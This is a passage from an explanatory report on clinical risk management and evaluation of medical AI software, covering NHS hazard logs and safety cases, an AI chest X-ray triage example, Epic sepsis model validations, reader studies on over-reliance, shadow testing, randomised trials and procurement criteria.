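| Any X-ray still unread after five days moves to the top of the queue | IT staff load back-dated test images and see them move; weekly reports over a three-month trial show that no X-ray waited more than six days |
| The software can move an X-ray up the queue, but cannot move an urgent request down | Engineers send 100 urgent test requests, and all of them keep their place |
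| Images from portable machines stay in date order | Test images from every machine in the hospital; a monthly check that no portable image received a rank |

The five-day limit accounts for most of the reduction in risk. The software is no more accurate, but a mistake now delays the patient by about five days instead of eight weeks, and so short a delay is very unlikely to change the outcome of lung cancer. The hospital can also check a waiting time much more easily than a model's error rate.

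But the limit only helps if there are enough radiologists. A software test can confirm that an old X-ray moves to the top of the queue, but not that anyone reads it. If the weekly reports showed X-rays waiting for three weeks, the officer would have to raise the likelihood to low or medium. The matrix gives both a score of 3, so it is too coarse to show an improvement from medium to low.

The log needs a separate entry for an error that affects many patients at once, for instance after a faulty software update. Several deaths count as catastrophic, and a catastrophic hazard scores 3 even when its likelihood is very low. The hospital would then have to argue that it could not practically reduce the risk further, perhaps after adding a way to switch the ranking off quickly.

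In the safety case report, the entry becomes part of a larger argument. The main claim might be that the software is safe enough to rank adult chest X-rays in this department. That depends on further claims that the team looked properly for hazards, that each residual risk is acceptable and that the controls will keep working. The claim about delayed cancers depends on the five-day limit, which in turn depends on the waiting-time reports and an assumption about staffing. Someone who doubts the main claim can trace it back to a report or an assumption and check that.

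### What counts as the initial risk?

The illustration follows one of several conventions for filling in the log. Safehand, a consultancy that runs more than 25 courses a year on the subject, finds that organisations fill in the columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in very different ways. It traces the confusion to the official guidance, which describes existing controls as measures "currently in place" that will stay in place. The initial risk takes account of "retained" controls, a term the guidance does not define.

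Safehand raises two problems with treating existing controls as the ones currently in place. It implies that the additional controls, on which the hospital bases its decision to go live, are not in place. And once the hospital introduces those controls, they become existing controls, so they seem to lower the initial risk when they should lower the residual risk.

In the X-ray example, someone updating the log a year after go-live could reasonably list the five-day limit as an existing control and change the initial rating from 4 to 2. The log would then show a risk of 2 both before and after the new controls. A manager looking for savings might conclude that the limit was unnecessary, even though it is the main thing protecting patients from the software's mistakes.

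Safehand counts a control as existing only if the clinical environment already provides it, as with professional training, common procedures and the limits of the product's intended use. It counts all other controls as additional. This sensible convention keeps the initial rating stable over time. But other organisations use different conventions, so a buyer cannot safely compare how much risk two suppliers say they have removed.

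### How the method compares with ISO 14971

Medical device manufacturers know most of this process from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. It too requires a plan, a search for hazards, estimates of severity and probability, controls, an evaluation of the remaining risk, and a review of what happens in use. The main differences are who does the work and what they must produce.

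| | ISO 14971 | DCB0129 and DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies it | The manufacturer | The manufacturer and the deployer, each for its own part |
| Which products | Medical devices | Health IT, whether or not it is a medical device |
| Which harms | Harm to people, property or the environment | Harm to patients |
| How to rate risk | The manufacturer sets its own scales and limits | NHS guidance supplies a matrix |
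| Who oversees it | People with suitable competence | A registered clinician |
| Main documents | A risk management file | A hazard log and a safety case report |

ISO 14971 also ranks types of control. A manufacturer should first try to make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and training last. Hospitals should use the same order, because training is often the easiest control to write into a log but also the one busy staff are most likely to forget.

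The English standards originally excluded medical devices. The 2018 versions included them, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018). The maker of an X-ray tool may now have to describe the same hazards in two formats. This duplication is a fair complaint about DCB0129 but a weaker one about DCB0160, because a manufacturer's ISO 14971 file cannot cover how long X-rays wait in a particular hospital.

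### How likely is a model to be wrong?

Ordinary software usually fails in the same way whenever the same conditions recur, so a tester who finds a fault can often get it fixed. A machine-learning model will always get some cases wrong, and a test can estimate how many. That ought to make likelihood easier to rate. The difficulty is that the verbal bands have no unit. The initial rating in the X-ray example was for a year of use at one hospital, but the safety officer could have chosen other units:

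| Unit | Chance of serious harm | Plausible band | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One X-ray | 1 in 10,000 | Very low | 2 |
| One patient with lung cancer | 1 in 100 | Low | 3 |
| One year at this hospital | About 65% | High | 4 |

The software and the patients are the same in every row, yet the risk is tolerable in the first and unacceptable in the last. Other industries have a partial remedy. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows verbal bands, but also bands such as "once per year on one site" or a numerical range of probabilities per year. A hospital could similarly write the unit beside each rating. A year of use is probably the most informative unit, because it reflects the number of patients exposed.

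The amount of test data also limits how low a rating the hospital can justify. If a model ranks *n* cancers without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To show that the software misranks fewer than 1% of cancers, the hospital would need about 300 cancers in a row without a mistake, which is three years' worth of its patients. Even then, the estimate would only hold while patients and scanners stayed roughly the same. This is another reason to prefer controls like the five-day limit, which work no matter how often the model is wrong.

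### Arguing for the safety of a learned component

A hospital's hazard log mostly treats the model as a box with an error rate. The University of York's AMLAS method gives developers a way to argue that they built and tested the model properly. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. At the end of each, the developer fills in a standard argument with its own claims and evidence, and together these arguments form a safety case for the model. An X-ray tool would go through them roughly like this:

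1. Scoping. The developer decides what the model must do for the whole service to be safe, in ordinary language: "X-rays that show lung cancer go to the front of the queue." The requirement also depends on how closely a clinician will check the output.
2. Safety requirements. The developer turns this into something measurable. A performance requirement might be to rank at least 95% of cancers as urgent. A robustness requirement might be to give the same answer when an image is rotated by up to 15 degrees.
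3. Data. The developer specifies what the data must contain and checks that it does. For a British product, the images should come from the types of machine that British hospitals use.
4. Learning. The developer trains several candidate models, tests them on data kept out of training, and records the reasons for choosing one of them and for setting its thresholds.
5. Verification. People sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on images that the developers have never seen.
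6. Deployment. The developer connects the model to the rest of the system and tests whether the whole still meets the original safety requirements.

The second stage is probably the hardest. A developer cannot measure a model's safety directly, only features such as its error rates, and some errors are much worse than others. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that misreads a 40 mph sign. Reading it as 30 is less dangerous than reading it as 70, but a simple accuracy score counts both as one error. They also describe a test on retinal scans in which a model classed 13 urgent cases as routine, while one specialist made that mistake 20 times. Such comparisons can help to set an acceptable error rate, but the result depends on which specialist is chosen, because specialists vary widely.

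The data stage can expose problems that don't show up in a headline accuracy figure. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney problems, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. In another study they cite, a model's measured errors fell by 30% when three eye specialists settled the correct answers by discussion instead of majority vote, which means some of the apparent error had come from the reference answers. A likelihood rating based on the majority-vote answers would have been wrong even if it had been calculated correctly.

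For verification data, unlike ordinary test data, testers look for realistic cases that will make the model fail. They keep these cases from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to pass those particular images without fixing the general weakness. AMLAS also allows mathematical proof, for instance that a small change to an image's pixel values cannot change the result. Such proofs are rigorous but can be hard to use. Hawkins and colleagues note that a guarantee about pixel values is little help in predicting how a car's camera will cope with rain. It would probably be as little help in predicting how a model will handle an image of a badly positioned patient.

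An AMLAS argument depends on the requirements from the first stage being correct, which the safety case for the wider system has to justify. A developer could therefore show that a model meets its 95% target even when the hospital's queue is so long that 95% is not enough. AMLAS also focuses on models trained on labelled examples before use, especially ones that sort things into categories, so it suits X-ray software much better than a chatbot.

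The method also takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies all of it to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process generates. A hospital could not produce most of these for a product it buys, because it doesn't have the training data or the development records. But it can ask the supplier for the safety argument, and use the supplier's requirements and test results when it rates its own hazards.

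### Can a safety case become paperwork?

People can write a safety case to defend a decision they have already made. The standard source for this objection is Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry into a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had been completed the year before. Haddon-Cave found that careful work on the safety case would have revealed the fire risk. He also found that those involved treated it as a box-ticking exercise because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe.

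Hospitals face similar pressures. The safety officer works for the organisation that wants the system, and may start the hospital's assessment after it has signed the contract. Oskrochi and colleagues report that officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, although they may have to challenge senior managers at a sensitive moment in a project. They also describe safety cases that were barely altered templates, were taken from another organisation without being adapted to the local setting, or were not updated after the system changed. The standards do not define what a good safety case is or provide for audits of its quality.

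The method adds to the problem because someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The ratings also leave room for adjustment, since a safety officer under pressure could lower the X-ray hazard's rating from 4 to 2 just by counting per X-ray instead of per year.

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", to discourage the assumption of safety. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written in-house by people who know the system. Without a safety case, a hospital would still decide whether to use the software, but nobody could inspect its reasons. If the hospital writes down that no X-ray waits more than six days, a weekly report can show that the claim is false.

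An outside reviewer can also help. Under the requirements in *Clinical Safety*, NHS England's clinical safety group reviews a supplier's plan, hazard log and safety case report before issuing a "Clinical Authority to Release". The group may also watch clinicians use the product. A supplier without a clinical safety officer cannot pass. These checks apply to certain NHS contracts, mostly outside hospitals, and do not cover compliance with device law.

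The objection is right about many of the documents but weaker as an argument against the method. Oskrochi and colleagues accept that having a safety case doesn't reliably indicate good risk management, but maintain that lacking one is a sign of poor practice, which seems about right. A buyer who wants to know whether a particular log is more than paperwork could ask what it changed. If no hazard ever led to a new control, a higher rating or a later launch, the log probably had little influence on the decision.

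### Legal force and the current review

Both standards rest on section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012. As NHS England explains, Parliament has since made stronger duties possible in two steps:

| In force from | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2025 | Section 95 of the Health and Care Act 2022 | The duty to "have regard to" information standards becomes a duty to comply |
| 5 February 2026 | Section 121 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The duty to comply can extend to IT providers |

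Neither step has changed the duty for the current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160, which is still only to "have regard to" them. In law, this generally means that a body must consider a standard properly and have a good reason for departing from it. NHS England nevertheless calls the current standards "mandatory" in its consultation paper, so many people understandably think they already are. A contract can separately require a supplier to comply, even if the general law does not.

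NHS England began its review with 11 focus groups of manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and other experts between January and July 2025. All the groups wanted to keep mandatory requirements, and they concluded that no existing standard could replace the two. Participants widely supported stricter rules for riskier products and lighter ones for the rest. The groups also found the current ways of checking compliance inadequate, and every group identified AI as a gap.

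NHS England then held a public consultation from June to 11 September 2026. It asked 41 questions, including whether the standards should still cover medical devices, whether they should still require a clinical safety officer, and whether experienced people who are not registered clinicians should be able to do that job. NHS England next plans to publish a response report with its proposals for revising the standards. It has said that some guidance and templates may change quickly but other changes will take longer.

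NHS England expects to change the standards mainly in response to answers to the second set of questions in its questionnaire. Its specific question about AI, in the optional third set, is only whether the implementation guidance should extend to AI. Respondents could propose new AI requirements in an open question in the second set. Unless enough of them did, the rules on AI may end up in guidance, while the duty to comply will probably cover only the revised standards.

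## How can a hospital tell whether the system will work on its own patients?

A hazard log needs an estimate of how often the software will be wrong at the hospital that uses it, but a supplier's figures usually come from somewhere else. They may not hold for different patients, different scanners or staff who keep records differently. Six kinds of evidence help to close this gap:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
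|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test set | The software works on data the developer chose | Other hospitals' patients and equipment; mistakes in the developer's definition of a correct answer |
| External validation | It works somewhere that had no part in building it | Differences between that hospital and this one |
| Reader study | Clinicians decide better with it than without it | Time pressure, interruptions and the normal mix of cases |
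| Local validation on past cases | It is accurate on this hospital's patients | Rare failures; faults in the live data feed |
| Shadow mode | It is accurate and reliable on live cases | Whatever depends on clinicians seeing the output |
| Randomised trial | Care or health improves when staff use it | Results in services that work differently; rare harms |

The order is only rough. A hospital in Ohio cannot learn from a large trial in Sweden whether its own scanner sends images in the right format, but it would probably find out by running the system in shadow mode for a week.

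### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems supplies patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that estimates each inpatient's risk of sepsis from their record. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

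*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospitals, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. The study compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%).

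About 12% of the patients that Epic's sepsis prediction model flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to assess eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they reassessed patients at every alert to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would need 109 assessments per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Clinicians were already treating most of the cases the model caught. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients an alert was most likely to help.

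Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of a correct answer. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores made after the intervention.

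A later Michigan study of 77,000 inpatients shows how much this timing matters. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the model's AUC was 0.87 across the whole stay, 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have picked up doctors' own suspicions from the tests and drugs they ordered.

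Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold for alerts, which produces more false alarms. That is true, but with a higher threshold the model would have missed even more cases than the 67% it did miss. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina, which linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. Even an inaccurate model could help by making staff think about sepsis more often, but other changes in care could also explain the link.

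Michigan's result did not hold everywhere either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the first model produced AUCs ranging from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83. Another hospital could not have predicted from the Michigan study alone where in that range its own AUC would fall.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a different type of model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

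| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The new version beat the old one at every site and fixed its worst fault. It kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had shown any suspicion of sepsis.

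The thresholds show why a hospital still has to look at its own data. If Emory had copied Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have received many more alerts than it needed to catch 60% of cases. Because each site tunes the model, each also runs a slightly different product.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour when no blood count was available and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so the model gave a usable warning in only about 42% of all cases there.

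### Why most alerts can be false

MetroHealth had the best AUC of the four, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The chest X-ray software in the earlier example had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but about 8% of its flags were correct because only 1% of patients had cancer. If 10% had cancer, the software would correctly flag 90 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag another 90, so 50% of its flags would be correct.

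In general, if *p* is the share of patients with the disease:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

A hospital can use the formula before it tests anything, because it usually has a fair idea of how common the disease is. It can also use the formula to work out what specificity it needs. For half the flags to be correct when 1% of patients have the disease, software with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.1%. If the supplier claims 94%, the hospital knows in advance that most flags will be false and can decide whether it has the staff to deal with them.

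### What the tool does to the people using it

A reader study tests how clinicians perform with an AI tool, which accuracy figures for the software alone do not show. Clinicians assess the same cases with and without the tool, and the gains can be large. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study of air around the lung, emergency specialists scored 42.6 points higher on subtle cases with AI help.

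The danger is that clinicians will rely on the tool even when it is wrong. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion*, the clearest measurement of this comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

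| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the problem in practice, because the researchers set out to win the readers' trust and then gave them wrong advice 30% of the time. The figures also compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy well below what people achieved unaided.

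*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 experiment with 20 radiology trainees, found that those with more training were much less likely to be misled by bad AI advice (odds ratio 0.09). The sample was small, and the trainees judged written descriptions instead of images.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, another 2026 study, trainees rated mammograms and then reconsidered their ratings after seeing the AI's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had flagged something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

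Staff in the NHS chest X-ray programme must read each image before opening the AI's result. This rule ensures that they form an independent first opinion, but the trainees had also formed one, and some of them gave it up. Explanations from the software don't reliably prevent this either, because they can increase trust in a wrong answer.

A reader study can only detect over-reliance if it includes enough cases where the software's suggestion is wrong. A hospital that sees such a study in a supplier's brochure should therefore look for the results on those cases, because clinicians' average performance can improve overall even while they do worse when the software is wrong.

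### Testing on past cases

A hospital can run the software on its own old images or records and compare the output with what it now knows about the patients. The cases should be consecutive, because staff who pick them by hand tend to remember the striking ones. The correct answer should come from later events, such as a biopsy or an entry in a cancer registry, since the original report may have missed the disease. The hospital should set its pass mark before it sees the results.

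The main difficulty is sample size. Suppose the software finds 45 of 50 local cancers. Its observed sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) is about 79% to 96%. The software could be missing anywhere from about one cancer in 25 to one in five. The hospital would need nearly 400 cancers to narrow the interval to about three percentage points either side.

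Specificity is much easier to measure because most patients are healthy. In six months, a hospital that takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, 1% of which show cancer, would collect 50 X-rays with cancer and 4,950 without. The 4,950 are enough to measure a specificity of 90% to within about one percentage point. A local test can therefore predict false alarms well, but it measures missed disease poorly unless the software is missing a great deal of it. If the true sensitivity were only 60%, for example, the test would probably reveal the problem, because the software would have less than a 1% chance of finding 40 or more of the 50 cancers.

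### Shadow mode

Shadow mode uses live cases, so it can show things that old images cannot, such as whether the data arrive on time, whether the software rejects images from one machine, and how well it performs on current patients.

Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, combined both methods at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. Their software can detect 124 findings on a chest X-ray, and each site must choose which ones move an image up the queue. The team estimated sensitivity from 1,282 past X-rays of patients with confirmed lung cancer. They then ran the software in shadow mode on 13,802 consecutive X-rays requested by GPs. Since they could not wait to see who developed cancer, they assumed 1% of these patients had a detectable tumour.

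| Findings that trigger priority | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of X-rays moved up | Prioritised X-rays per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 90.0% | 10.8% | 12 |
| 32 | 95.9% | 79.1% | 21.6% | 23 |
| 41 | 97.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 39 |

The trusts chose 32 findings. Compared with 18, this would prioritise about seven more cancers among the 13,802 X-rays, and nearly 1,500 more images without cancer. The choice depends on how many X-rays the radiologists can read quickly, so no regulator could have made it for them. The team also used the results to prepare its DCB0160 safety case and to put actual numbers in the hazard log.

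The sensitivity figures are flattering, however, because the team included a cancer only if the original radiology report had described an abnormality that needed follow-up. Someone had therefore already noticed every cancer in the test, so it cannot show whether the software finds cancers that radiologists miss. The researchers, who include an employee of the supplier, reasonably reply that the tool was not meant to rank X-rays that look normal.

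Shadow mode also keeps the alerts from affecting the data used to judge them. After launch, clinicians who see a sepsis alert may order more blood cultures and antibiotics, and researchers use those orders to decide who had sepsis. An alert can then be counted as correct because of the orders it prompted. Wong and colleagues found no sign that sepsis rates had changed at their four sites, but they could not rule out this effect.

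*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model by running it silently at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group based in Boston. Over nearly six months and 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the study used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and few of those patients had sepsis, so the model could easily rank them as low risk. The figures for admitted patients are probably more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts on its wards.

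Many shadow tests are less thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples, nearly all of which reported technical measures such as AUC. Far fewer checked the outputs against the correct answers for the local patients. There are no formal guidelines for shadow testing, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that some of the researchers want it to become mandatory. Even a perfect shadow test would not show whether the tool saves time or changes decisions, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out.

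### What 300 uses without harm can prove

After shadow mode, a hospital often begins live use with a small pilot. If nobody is harmed in 300 uses, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about 1 in 100. This follows from the rule of three, the 3/*n* limit used earlier for misranked cancers. If the true rate of harm is *r*, the chance of 300 harmless uses in a row is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* reaches about 1%.

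If a hospital uses a system 10,000 times a year, a harm rate just under 1% would still mean almost 100 harmed patients a year. The hospital would need about 30,000 uses without harm to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

The rule also assumes that the uses are independent and that someone would notice any harm. Three hundred X-rays from one scanner provide little evidence of how the system will perform on another, and a missed tumour may not be discovered for a year. A pilot with no reported harm is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems to the people running it.

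### Randomised trials

A randomised trial compares patients whose care includes the tool with similar patients whose care does not, so it measures the combined effect of the software, the clinicians and the service around them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that provides some of the strongest evidence for any medical AI.

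The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system determined whether each mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
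| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after screening missed them. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the effect of AI could have been anything from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase.

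The trial did achieve its stated aim of showing that AI was not much worse. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the top of the interval was just below that. A hospital can fairly conclude that this use of AI finds more cancers at screening for less work, but not yet that fewer women will have a cancer that screening missed. By a rough calculation, a trial would need more than a million women to have a good chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

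The result also depends on how many radiologists read each mammogram. In the United States one radiologist normally does, so an American hospital would be comparing AI with a different standard.

The best British trial of chest X-ray software had a more discouraging result. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covered 93,326 X-rays requested by GPs at five NHS trusts. The software analysed all of them, but it moved abnormal ones to the front of the queue only on randomly chosen days.

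| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritisation on | Prioritisation off |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

The only statistically significant change was that patients got their X-ray reports about half a day sooner. They then waited just as long for everything else. The researchers suggest that the trusts lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and to arrange the next tests. Some of the researchers had earlier run a smaller study in which radiographers read each X-ray at once and sent patients for a CT scan the same day. That reduced the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. The trial's researchers now advise hospitals not to use AI to reorder this kind of queue.

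The Greater Manchester team had carefully tuned this same function, and the two papers came out two days apart. The Manchester test may well predict correctly which X-rays the software will flag, but it was not designed to measure whether flagging them gets patients diagnosed sooner.

The trial suggests that AI may be more useful as a second opinion. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the radiologist reported as normal and the AI marked as abnormal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found something abnormal. But the AI and the radiologists disagreed on 30% of all X-rays, so following up every disagreement would be a lot of work.

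Such trials are rare because they are expensive and manufacturers have little reason to pay for them. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors reward companies for getting authorised and that insurers often pay for authorised devices whether or not they improve health. Published results may also make the systems look better than they are. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found positive main results in 81% of 86 trials, but researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing ones.

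Hospitals could probably run more trials than they do. Switching a feature on and off on random days, as the British trial did, is much simpler than randomly assigning individual patients, and a regional network could do it during an ordinary rollout.

### Results by patient group

Software that works well on average can still work badly for some groups of patients. In the Swedish trial, the benefit held across age groups and levels of breast density. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

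At Mass General Brigham, the AUC of the sepsis model was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients. The gap was larger between levels of clinical urgency, with an AUC of 0.95 for patients whom emergency staff had classed as less urgent and 0.74 for those who needed immediate attention. A hospital that checked only sex and race would have missed the group in which the model was worst at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without.

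Small numbers make these checks hard for one hospital to do. If 10 of the 50 cancers in a local test are in patients from one ethnic group and the software finds nine, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in that group runs from about 60% to 98%. Few hospitals can show on their own that a tool works equally well for everyone. But they can find out whether larger studies included patients like theirs, and record any untested group as an open hazard in the log.

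### Should every hospital run its own test?

The sepsis studies make a strong case for local testing. The same product ranged from useless to fairly good at different hospitals, and even the improved version needed very different thresholds. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* (Borycki, Peute and colleagues, 2025) includes in its list of known safety problems with medical AI the purchase of an algorithm without establishing that it is valid at the site. Wong and colleagues also recommend local validation and note that health systems commonly skip it.

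One objection to testing at every hospital is that it takes time from radiologists, IT staff and analysts, and small hospitals may have no analysts. Another is that if the tool is good, patients miss its benefits while the hospital tests it. The result may also be wrong by chance. Suppose every hospital tests the software on 50 cancers and accepts it if it finds at least 43. Software with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail at about one hospital in eight, and software with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass at about one in five. Hospitals could therefore disagree about the same software purely by chance.

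The best approach is probably to combine pooled and local testing. Hospitals that share a product can pool their cases to measure sensitivity and results by patient group, as the seven Manchester trusts did. Each site would still run a short shadow test of what differs locally and can be checked with few cases of disease, such as the data connection, the number of alerts and the threshold. A site should test more if it tunes the model itself, if its patients differ from those in earlier studies, or if no clinician will check the output.

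## What do buyers ask suppliers to document and to promise?

Hospitals depend on suppliers for facts that testing can't reveal, such as where the training data came from, who can see patients' images and how often the model will change. Buyers ask for these facts in standard documents before they sign. But the documents describe the product at the time of sale, so buyers also need a contract that sets out what the supplier must do afterwards.

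### England's standard form

In England, the main document is the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) form. NHS England's *How Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) works* requires the manufacturer to complete a form for each version of its product and supply it on request. The hospital then checks the answers. NHS England's *Conduct a DTAC assessment* suggests specialists for each of the form's five parts.

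| Part of the form | Who might check it | What it helps the hospital find out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical safety | Clinical safety officer | Whether the manufacturer has a hazard log and safety case under DCB0129 |
| Data protection | Information governance staff | What personal data the product uses and where they go |
| Technical security | Cybersecurity manager | Whether the product meets basic security standards |
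| Interoperability | Technical architect | Whether it can exchange data with the hospital's other systems |
| Usability and accessibility | Business analyst | Whether the intended users, including disabled people, can use it |

None of the five parts covers whether the product improves care or is worth its price. Chest X-ray software could be secure, accessible, easy to connect and supplied with a competent hazard log, but still find too few extra cancers to justify buying it. NHS England also excludes general-purpose software that staff happen to use in a hospital.

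The law does not require the form, but NHS England's *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* calls it essential, and buyers treat it as a minimum standard. A hospital should complete the assessment even for a free trial, record which version it assessed, and check again when an upgrade changes the answers. If one trust buys for several, it has to do the assessment, but the others remain responsible for making sure the product meets the requirements.

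The current version dates from February 2026. It has 25% fewer questions than the old one, according to NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*, partly because NHS England removed questions that other NHS processes already cover. techUK, a trade association, reports that the redesign followed industry complaints about complexity, duplication and inconsistent interpretation. NHS England now tells hospitals not to write their own versions, though they can ask extra questions that don't repeat the form.

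NHS bodies often buy software through a purchasing framework, an agreement between a central buyer and a list of suppliers that have passed entry checks. Checks like those for the NHS chest X-ray programme keep out suppliers that lack basic approvals, but buyers learn little from them about which product suits a particular department. The buyer and supplier also still have to agree the contract. NHS Resolution, which covers NHS organisations against negligence claims, advises buyers to make sure it contains suitable requirements, warranties and liability levels for AI.

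### The American disclosure rule

American hospitals have had a legal right to some of this information since January 2025. A federal rule, HTI-1, applies to federally certified patient-record systems, which hospitals rely on to take part in certain Medicare programmes. If such a system offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, the system's developer must make 31 facts about the tool available to users. These "source attributes" include the tool's funding source, intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The developer must also manage the tool's risks. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified record systems.

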